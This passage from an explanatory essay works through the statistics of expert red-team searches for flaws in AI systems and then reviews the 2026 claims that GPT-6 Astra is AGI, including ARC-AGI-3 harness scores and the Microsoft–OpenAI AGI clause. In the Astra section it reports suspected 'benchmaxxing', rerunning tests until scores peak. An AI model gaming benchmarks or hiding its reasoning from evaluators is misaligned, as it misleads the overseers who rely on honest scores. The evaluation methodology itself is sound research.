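The calculation assumes that every probe is independent. In practice, experts probe through conversation, and one who asks ten questions about the same bridge mostly learns whether the system understands that bridge. If ten such questions are worth only one independent probe, the larger search has 21,600 probes instead of 216,000, and its limit rises to 14 failures in 100,000. Experts also have the same ideas. If all 300 start with the trick questions circulating online that month, all but the first will learn very little from them.

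Experts also choose different questions from the ones users ask. If the experts' questions are a hundred times as likely to expose a flaw, the chatbot's limit of 17,000 failures a week falls to 170. But if many users want something that no expert thinks to try, such as a knitting pattern in Welsh, the search sets no limit on how often those requests fail. To estimate how often users will see a failure, testers need a random sample of real requests. The experts' questions are more useful for judging whether a system is AGI, because a weakness can matter even if few users run into it.

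Someone with automated tools, access to the system's internal workings and a bounty for each flaw will find more in an hour than a volunteer with a chat window, so expert-hours aren't a standard measure of how thorough a search was. Professionals used the Go program KataGo for years without finding the ring attack, and then a program trained to look for weaknesses found it. Hassabis himself expects people who check AI-written code to use other AI tools. Kaur (2026) argues more generally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failure rate depends on how testers look for failures and what they count as one, as well as on the model, so it can change even when the model hasn't.

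The rate at which experts find flaws will probably also change during the search. They get better as they learn how the system behaves, and worse when they run out of ideas. The rule of three then gives an upper bound only on the average rate over the search. If the experts were just becoming good at finding flaws in week eight, an eight-week search that found none is a poor guide to what they would have found in week nine.

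### How much should an empty search change someone's mind?

The probability that the system's flaw rate is below the limit depends partly on what was known about the system beforehand, so "95 percent confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends openly including such knowledge when no event has yet occurred. It warns that an upper limit chosen to be cautious can backfire when people use it in later decisions.

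Suppose a system is either *sound*, with one obvious flaw per 100,000 expert-hours, or *flawed*, with one per 1,000. The ten-person search would find nothing 98 percent of the time if the system is sound and 9 percent of the time if it is flawed, so an empty result is nearly eleven times as likely from a sound system. Someone who thought the two were equally likely before the search should be about 91 percent sure afterwards that the system is sound. A sceptic who gave it only a 10 percent chance of being sound should be 54 percent sure, so the two can reasonably still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If 300 experts also found nothing, both should be almost certain that the system isn't flawed in this sense, because a flawed system would almost never get through 36,000 hours of searching without a flaw being found.

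Distinguishing a good system from a slightly better one is much harder. Kaur calculates how often a model would pass 520 test prompts without a failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would do so 59 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would do so 77 percent of the time. A clean result is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely from the better model, and hardly anyone should change their mind because of it.

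The same formula applies to experts. Suppose we want to know whether a system has one obvious flaw per 12,000 hours or one per 24,000. Experts would have to search for a total of about 55,000 hours without finding a flaw before that result was ten times as likely from the better system. Two months would be enough for 300 experts, but one month wouldn't.

### Estimating what the experts haven't found

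The failures a search finds also provide information about the ones it missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to use this kind of information while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and ecologists later used similar methods to estimate how many species they had not yet seen.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind of failure is

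number of kinds seen exactly once / number of probes

This works because any probe in the record can be treated as if it were the next one. It would reveal a new kind of failure only if no other probe had revealed that kind. The share of probes that revealed a kind of failure no other probe did is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind.

Two panels might each probe a different system 10,000 times and record 60 failures. The first panel's failures fall into 15 kinds, four of which occurred only once. Its chance of seeing a new kind on the next probe is about 4 in 10,000, so at six probes an hour it can expect one roughly every 400 hours. The second panel's failures fall into 40 kinds, 30 of which occurred only once, so at the same pace it can expect a new kind about every 55 hours. Although both systems fail equally often, the first panel has already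 found most of the kinds of failure in its system, while the second still has many left to find.

The estimate is rough when the counts are small, since a count of four could easily have been two or seven. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that holds however the kinds are distributed. For *N* independent samples, the estimate is, with at least 95 percent probability, within

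1/*N* + 2.42 √(ln 80 / *N*)

of the true value. For 10,000 probes, this comes to about five percentage points, which is no help with an estimate of 0.04 percent. The guarantee covers the worst possible case, so the error will usually be much smaller, but a panel shouldn't report the estimate to several decimal places.

If the experts find no failures, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. Software testers avoid this by counting every kind of behaviour, including correct behaviour. For example, they might record which route through the program's code each test takes. If 50 of 10,000 tests took a route that no other test took, the chance that the next test will take a new route is about 0.5 percent. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that, if no errors have appeared so far, this is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one, because an error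 would be a new kind of behaviour. A panel could try something similar by sorting all its probes by topic and by the skill they require. This would be less exact than recording routes through code, because two people might sort the same conversation differently.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these methods from ecology into software testing. He studied *fuzzers*, programs that test other software by feeding it many automatically generated inputs. Like human experts, many fuzzers use earlier results to choose their next test, which breaks the assumption that samples are independent. Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved as the tests continued. This is encouraging, but he called the study preliminary, and a fuzzer generates far more tests than any panel of people could.

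Böhme also gives a reason not to allow every system the same two months. In 2017, Google ran trillions of tests a day on more than 50 open-source projects and gave each roughly the same amount of time. Some searches stopped making progress within hours, while others were still finding new behaviour days later. A panel could instead keep searching until the chance of finding a new kind of failure falls below a level the organisers chose in advance.

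Another check is to have two panels search separately. If each finds 20 kinds of failure and 16 are the same, there are probably about 25 in total (20 × 20 / 16). If only two are the same, there are probably about 200, and both panels have missed most of them. The true totals are likely to be higher, because both panels will tend to find the failures that are easy to find.

### Why testing can't prove extreme reliability

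Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through the same arithmetic for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every ten billion hours on average. Testers running a single copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could still expect to wait 114 years.

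Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on any given input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would become reliable enough for an aircraft after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug is harder to find than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. A developer who repairs an AI system after every reported flaw would have the same difficulty. The repairs may well help, but experts would need an enormous amount of testing to show that the repairs had made the system almost perfect.

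In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and backup systems. They concluded that even all of these combined would often fall short by several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini later wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had since made very long tests possible, but that this made other doubts more important. Testers also have to trust the software that runs the test and the person or program that decides which answers are right. If Hassabis's experts recognise only half the flaws they trigger, a 36,000-hour search that finds nothing rules out flaw rates above one per 6,000 hours, not one per 12,000. More hours won't help with any kind of flaw that the experts never recognise.

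The time needed to mark answers also limits how quickly anyone can test an AI system. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could verify extreme reliability in just over a year if a system received only one input a day in normal use and each test took a tenth of a second. Marking can be that fast when a computer checks sums, but not when a lawyer has to read each legal opinion.

Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that others had credited them with a fixed numerical limit they never proposed. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

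Human-level reliability is also a far easier target than a billion safe flights. Once the organisers choose an acceptable rate of obvious flaws, they can work out how long the search must be. Suppose they allow an AGI no more than one obvious flaw per 1,800 hours of probing, which is about the number of hours a person works in a year. By the rule of three, 5,400 hours of searching without finding such a flaw would be enough, and 45 experts could finish that in a month. The choice of 1,800 hours is arbitrary, and an hour of hostile questions is much harder than an hour of ordinary work.

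### Measuring the time to a flaw

In the May version of his test, Hassabis described how long experts should need to find a flaw. Testers could measure how long experts actually take and report that time for every system, instead of only a pass or fail. If experts needed five hours on average to find an obvious flaw in last year's model and 200 hours in this year's, that would be progress, even though both models failed. The UK AI Security Institute already records a similar measure, the time experts need to defeat a model's safeguards.

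The search has to be measured in expert-hours rather than calendar time, because 300 experts can do in one working day what takes ten experts two months. The exception is flaws that only show up over time, such as the system forgetting what an expert taught it, because adding experts doesn't make these flaws appear sooner.

Timing the discovery of a single flaw gives a very imprecise estimate of the average search time. If a panel finds the first flaw after 100 hours, the true average could be anywhere from 27 to about 4,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence. A panel that continues until it finds ten flaws can narrow the range to between about 0.6 and 2.1 times the average it observed. It would have to count each kind of flaw only once, or ten versions of the same mistake would look like ten discoveries. Because the easiest flaws tend to be found first, the gaps between discoveries will usually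 grow, so the panel should publish all the times and not only their average.

Kaur writes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model. A laboratory could easily publish how many outside experts tested the model, how many hours they worked and how many flaws they found. Without those numbers, readers can't interpret a statement that outside experts tested a model for a month.

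### Questioning people in the same way

Even a perfectly measured rate of flaws needs a human baseline. If experts find one obvious flaw per 1,800 hours of testing a machine, that could be much better or much worse than the rate they would find in a competent person, because hardly anyone has ever been questioned for that long by people looking for flaws.

Kaur explains why a control group matters. An empty search, one that finds no flaw, is useful evidence only if it is more likely for a good system than for a bad one. In Kaur's invented example, one search finds a flaw in 90 percent of bad systems and 10 percent of good ones, so an empty result is nine times as likely for a good system. Another finds a flaw in 90 percent of bad systems and 85 percent of good ones, so an empty result is only 1.5 times as likely for a good system, and even five in a row are weaker evidence than one from the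 first search. Both searches catch 90 percent of bad systems, so testers can tell them apart only by also trying them on good ones.

For AGI, a person is the obvious example of a system that should pass. If the experts also questioned people, without being told which subjects were human, the results would show whether anyone could pass their search.

Suppose experts spend 2,400 hours testing the machine and 2,400 testing people, and find no flaws in the machine and six in the people. If the true rates were equal, each flaw would be equally likely to turn up in either, and the chance of all six turning up in people would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. The machine is therefore probably more reliable. If the experts had found only two flaws, both in people, the chance would be 25 percent, which is too high to conclude much.

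No one person can answer questions on every subject, as the machine is expected to, so the organisers would need a lawyer for the legal questions and a chemist for the chemical ones. Ordinary adults should answer the everyday questions. To keep the experts asking the questions from guessing which side is the machine, the organisers would have to limit each conversation to one subject and delay the machine's answers to a human pace. Some experts would still guess correctly. The organisers could ask the experts to write down their guesses at the end, and check whether they had judged the side they believed was the machine more harshly.

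People also learn from earlier questions and get tired. A chemist who falls for a trick on Monday will recognise it on Tuesday. This learning is a human strength, so the organisers shouldn't try to remove it. They should, however, give people normal working hours and breaks, because bad answers at the end of a twelve-hour session reflect tiredness rather than ability.

A panel should also show that it can find flaws that are definitely there. The organisers could include a weaker model, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA, or secretly instruct a few copies of the system to make a particular kind of mistake. If the experts found no flaws in the real system, that result would be much more convincing if they had found 18 of 20 planted flaws than if they had found three. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so finding 18 of 20 doesn't mean that the panel would find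 90 percent of natural flaws.

### What to settle before the search starts

The organisers have to define an obvious flaw before anyone has seen the system's answers. Otherwise, disputes about each failure will become disputes about whether the system should pass. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, found a similar problem with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't specify how to measure robustness. They argue that nobody can assess it without first stating which aspect of performance has to stay stable, what changes it has to withstand and how much deterioration is tolerable.

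A definition for Hassabis's test could have the same parts. For example, a failure might count as an obvious flaw if at least nine out of ten competent people succeed at the same task with the same information. The system would also have to fail at least half the time when experts repeat the task in new conversations and different wordings. This would exclude an isolated slip in arithmetic and include an inability to plan overnight journeys. People can argue about the figures before the test starts. Experts will still disagree about some cases, so the rules should also specify how many of them must confirm a flaw.

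The stopping rule matters just as much. The organisers should fix the total number of hours in advance, with a minimum for each domain, or choose a rule based on the Good–Turing estimate and follow it. Otherwise, a developer could stop the search after 500 hours without a failure and announce that experts found nothing, or a sceptic could keep extending it until any imperfect system failed.

They also have to decide how many flaws to allow. Hassabis would allow none, which is simple but surprisingly harsh. A search of 36,000 hours can exclude rates above one flaw per 12,000 hours if it finds none. A system three times as good as that, with one flaw per 36,000 hours, would still fail the search 63 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, it would need to average no more than one flaw per 700,000 hours. The rule also gets harsher as the panel grows, so a developer with an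 excellent system would have good reason to prefer a small panel.

Allowing a flaw or two makes the test fairer but requires a longer search. The next table assumes that the organisers test ten domains separately and want to rule out a rate above one flaw per 1,800 hours in each, with 95 percent confidence. The last column is for a system whose flaw rate is a tenth of this limit in every domain.

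| Flaws allowed in each domain | Hours for each domain | Experts needed for two months | Chance that the good system passes all ten domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,400 | About 225 | 5% |
| 1 | 8,500 | About 355 | 42% |
| 2 | 11,300 | About 470 | 77% |

Hassabis's "few hundred" experts for two months is about the right number for ten broad domains, but 100 separate subjects would need ten times as many people. The table's estimates are also based on the assumptions that the flaws are independent and that the experts recognise all of them, so a careful organiser would add more hours.

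If the developer changes the model, its instructions or its harness during the search, the count of hours should start again. The flaw rate may also change if the system learns from its conversations. To keep the calculation valid, the organisers could reset most copies to the same starting point before each conversation. Experts would use these copies to look for flaws in what the system can already do. A smaller number of copies could remember everything for the full two months, so that experts can find out whether the system can learn.

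## Who decides whether a system is AGI, and what happened with GPT-6 Astra?

Nobody had agreed on rules like these when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president suggested the model might be AGI. Three days later the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train it, said it was. Neither had a test result that others accepted as settling the question, and no institution had the authority to decide it.

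### The claims

Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI's official account didn't use the term AGI, and its launch posts listed benchmark results instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

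On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that 400,000 more Nvidia processors were on the way. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Huang gave no reasons for his claim, and his financial interest makes his word alone weak evidence for it.

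He had also announced AGI before. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 he told Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. Since he believed AGI in that sense already existed, his September announcement must have used another definition, or no particular one.

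The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, said that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman and says he relied on OpenAI's description of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. It attributes this wording to OpenAI's charter, but the charter refers to economically valuable work. That description is not a test either. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans it refers to, what the system has to be smarter at, and with what tools.

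On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web contrasts the two statements, but both could be right. A system can be dangerous long before it is general, and Pachocki was writing about whether laboratories can control and monitor their models.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

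The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. The best model scored 0.5 percent on it when it came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these results for Astra on unpublished games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
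| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The trained model is the same in both columns. With the standard harness, Astra can carry its thinking from one request to the next only by writing it in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for the model to preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

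With the standard harness, Astra probably used much of its reasoning to reconstruct what it had already worked out, like someone who is learning a board game but loses their memory after every turn and has only their notes to go on. On the games it solved with both the standard harness and the adapter, it finished about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used about half as many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Extra reasoning also helped enormously with the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter, which fits this explanation. But the explanation doesn't account for why Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

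The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high effort and more than 61 with no reasoning.

ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra fell well short of that standard. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to rely on notes. They had no scratch pad. Nobody knows how well people would do under the standard harness's conditions, so the 62.7 percent has no proper human baseline.

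The adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so outsiders are less able to check how Astra reached its answers. ARC Prize includes both harnesses in its public testing code and plans to report both kinds of score from now on. Its account doesn't support Live Science's description of the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, although that baseline leaves out people who didn't finish the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

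Even so, ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence. The foundation had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it would be unfair to say it raised its standard after Astra met it.

ARC Prize's plans for its next benchmark are more open to that charge. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (the ability of an AI system to make better AI systems). Most people can't do much of either. By François Chollet's criterion, failing a task counts against a machine only if ordinary people find the task easy, and improving an AI system isn't easy for them.

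### How much of the claim did anyone test?

On 10 September the AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It first noted that no generally accepted test exists.

Independent ARC-AGI-3 results were available for Astra itself. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to originate something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. The Society also said that Astra had not been evaluated directly on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra has no hands, so it could hardly take some of the tests the Society lists, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

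A new model can be worse than an older one at some tasks. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own benchmarks, found Astra worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about long documents. Results from an older GPT are therefore weak evidence about Astra, particularly for the imitation game, where a paragraph of instructions determined whether a model passed.

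The reverse mistake is to credit Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. The Society points out that the proof came from a more capable internal model, while Astra formalised and checked it. The proof may be strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that the model it released can do original mathematics at that level.

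OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 57.9 percent on a test of command-line work and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business processes that involve several applications. These scores show that Astra often fails at the kind of work OpenAI's charter is about. Judging how close it is to human ability would require knowing how office workers do on the same processes.

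OpenAI also changed some of its published figures. An early draft of the announcement gave 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the final version gave 99.9. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table. OpenAI had replaced the result at maximum effort with the best of six results, which made little difference here. It also cut its published figure for Astra's rate of hallucinations, or invented facts, from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed such shifts to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes until the score peaks. Their suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI may instead have been correcting errors, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

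Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and behind models from Anthropic and Meta. If the index measures what people mean by general intelligence, Astra has no better claim to be AGI than the model it replaced. Someone defending Astra's claim would have to argue that the index doesn't measure what improved, and ARC-AGI-3 gives some reason to think so.

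### The case for calling it AGI

The strongest case for the claim also starts with ARC-AGI-3. Astra worked out the rules of games it hadn't seen before, usually in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them. This counts against the long-standing criticism that language models repeat patterns from their training data and struggle with anything really new. Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates and rules in a compact shorthand that it made up as it went along, and used them to plan sequences of moves. In a separate trial that let it run code, it built navigation software for a maze game, then added programs for combat and for tracking moving guards as the game introduced them.

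This kind of learning, together with useful work in law, engineering, mathematics and software, comes close to what many people meant by AGI before it existed. To count as AGI on the Levels of AGI scale, a system only has to perform as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that predicting the next word of a text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a machine that masters language gains much broader abilities. He accepts that people are different, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still play chess or compose music. But he sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in language models, and current models can also use other software where they are weak. Even if he is right that mastering language gives a model breadth, Astra's failures in long documents and business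 processes concern how well it does the work.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but accuses independent critics of redefining AGI to be closer to superintelligence. It mainly criticises Gary Marcus, who Forrester says helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then turned to the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester is right that several of those tasks are beyond nearly everyone. Its complaint that Marcus turned to them after helping with the definition is weaker, because he and Brundage published the list in December 2024, well before the definition and almost two years before Astra.

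Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, tried Astra and told Musser that he could do everything it does himself, only more slowly. He also found that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel concedes a lot with the first remark, because a system that matched an experienced researcher at everything he can do would meet most definitions of AGI. But Astra may still lack some of Goertzel's abilities, since he said only that he could do what it does.

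### Astra and expert probing

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and felt vindicated by its notes, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But nobody knew how robust this ability was, which he called "THE key question". He suspected that Astra would do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. As far as he knew, no AI had completed any of the ten tasks in his bet. He described his view as very tentative.

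Marcus also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got an early look at Astra. Someone from the legal software company Harvey, for example, praised in OpenAI's announcement the model's approach to legal work. Early users like these may be honest, but they are the wrong people to rely on for finding flaws, because a company that builds products on a model spends its time making it succeed.

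There was also very little time for testing, because Huang made his declaration three days after the launch. OpenAI had promised access to a limited set of organisations first and to paying customers in the following days. Even if 300 experts had all got access at once and worked eight hours a day for those three days, they would have put in only 7,200 hours. If they had found no obvious flaws, the rule of three would have ruled out only rates above one per 2,400 hours. If each expert instead gave 120 hours over a month, the panel would put in 36,000 hours, and finding no flaws would set a limit five times as strict. Demis Hassabis, who proposed the test, evidently wasn't persuaded, since in October he still put AGI two to three years away.

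Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, made a prediction that such a panel could check. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good standard for an obvious flaw because it specifies who should be able to do the task. But the prediction is only a forecast, and is no better as evidence than Brockman's belief in the claim.

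ARC Prize's games, Artificial Analysis's benchmarks and the reactions of ordinary users are not the kind of search Hassabis described, although users spend far more hours with a model than any panel could. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Most of the feedback was negative. He judged the model very intelligent but very unwise. He said it could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

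Repeatedly misunderstanding simple instructions could well be an obvious flaw, since it would soon get a new office assistant into trouble. But people annoyed with a model are more likely to write about it, and nobody counted the instructions it understood. The reactions also concern a later model, so they can't settle whether the September one was AGI.

### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned

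For six months, Microsoft and OpenAI had a formal procedure for deciding whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, and some of those rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could originally decide when this had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed the history of the AGI clause on his blog, also describes a reported profit test. Its threshold was $100 billion, the total profit to which Microsoft and other investors were entitled.

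A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. As Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to the models through its cloud service would also last until AGI, but it would keep access to the technology itself through 2032, including models past the AGI threshold.

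OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to want AGI confirmed early, and Microsoft had a reason to want it confirmed late. An independent panel was a sensible answer to that conflict, but it couldn't have acted until OpenAI made a declaration for it to verify. It would also have needed a definition of AGI, and because experts disagree on one, the choice of members could have largely determined the verdict. Experts who follow Hendrycks and colleagues would refuse to certify a system with no long-term memory, while experts who agree with Agüera y Arcas would have certified one years ago.

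OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that they scrapped the AGI clause. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft lost its exclusivity, but a person familiar with its position told reporters that it had gained certainty in return, because it no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

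Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) ("OpenAI and Microsoft bury AGI contract before AGI is even created") adds that no panel remains to declare that AGI has been reached and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, his words had no contractual effect on Microsoft. Under the October agreement, it would have mattered legally to both companies whether his words counted as a declaration of AGI.

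### Judging the definition first

If a new panel were to meet, it would have to choose among rival definitions before it looked at any system. Aguilera Briones designed his framework of June 2026 for this step. He rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria. The table applies them to two popular kinds of definition, using his ratings:

| Criterion | Question | AGI as beating humans at cognitive tasks | AGI in OpenAI's charter |
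|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent people agree on the result of a test? | Partial | Partial |
| Generality | Does it require breadth, across domains fixed in advance? | Low | Partial |
| Autonomy | Does it state whether the system must set its own goals? | Low | Partial |
| Reference standard | Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with? | Low | Partial |
| Stability | Does the same rule give comparable results over time? | Unstable | Partial |

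He refuses to add up the ratings because a total would hide the disagreements he wants people to see. A definition can rate highly on the autonomy criterion even if it doesn't require an AGI to have its own goals, as long as it makes this clear.

Huang's claim can't be included in the table because he gave no definition to rate. The phrase "generally smarter than humans" would probably rate low on everything except perhaps generality because, as Rebecca Johnson's questions show, it doesn't specify the humans, the tasks or the conditions.

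The criteria also show that the reported profit test was flawed because it didn't measure breadth. A company could pass with one enormously profitable product that did a single thing. The test's advantages are that accountants could agree on whether OpenAI had met it and that the threshold stays the same from year to year.

An audit of who controls the definition of AGI accompanies the ratings. It covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by someone with a stake in the verdict to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. People would distrust such a standard even if its technical content were good. He does not treat having a stake as proof of dishonesty.

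ARC Prize does fairly well in such an audit. It has two roles, since it wrote ARC-AGI-3 and also certifies the scores, but it is a non-profit and published the lower score alongside the higher one. OpenAI would do badly if it judged its own models by its own charter. Nvidia would do worse, because it wrote no standard and profits when people believe the claim.

Aguilera Briones admits that his criteria are not neutral, since he chose them to settle disputes in public. Someone who wanted to forecast progress or give an early warning of danger would weigh them differently. He also states that a low rating doesn't mean that a definition misdescribes intelligence. Likewise, a high rating can't show that a definition is right, because it could be precise, broad and stable and still leave out something essential, such as learning. A panel can therefore use the framework to identify usable definitions,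 but not to decide which one is right.

### Does anyone need a verdict?

Some people would prefer to drop the question of whether a system is AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the reliability study of AI agents, titled a 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone". Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. OpenAI's president then used the term to launch a product.

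*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the market didn't react to Huang's announcement. This seems to count against Aguilera Briones's argument that whoever fixes the definition of AGI can move company valuations. But investors may have ignored Huang because he had no authority to fix the definition. A ruling by an independent panel that ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would surely have moved both companies' valuations.

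The most consequential decision about Astra's release didn't depend on whether it was labeled an AGI either. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety rules. According to Axios, such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to test the model further and restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The problem of who decides remained, because OpenAI was judging its own model.

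Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", since nothing suggests that intelligence stops or changes character there. If so, a yes-or-no verdict loses information. A hospital choosing an AI system wants to know how often it misreads a scan, and would learn almost nothing from hearing that it is an AGI.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that contracts and policies already use the term AGI and need a yes or no answer, for example to settle whether a payment is due. The AGI clause worried Microsoft enough that it gave up exclusive rights to have it removed. Yet the companies' solution favours the sceptics, because they replaced the clause with dates and a cap on payments, which any accountant can check, rather than with a better definition of AGI.

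Governments can sometimes do the same by writing rules about particular abilities, such as hacking. If a law does refer to AGI, somebody has to apply the definition. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that adopt a foreign laboratory's definition. He doesn't object to shared standards, but thinks a country should be able to audit and contest them, certify systems locally, and withdraw if a standard stops serving the public.

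Whether a developer gains from having its system declared AGI can also depend on the rules. OpenAI stood to gain under the October 2025 agreement if the panel said yes, but it would gain from a no under a law that required a licence for any AGI. With such a law in place, Brockman might have chosen his words at the launch very differently. The consequences of a mistake also depend on the purpose of the decision. A safety regulator might reasonably treat a borderline system as AGI in order to act early, while a court deciding whether to end payments worth billions should want much stronger proof. The two could therefore both be right even if they reached opposite verdicts on the same model.
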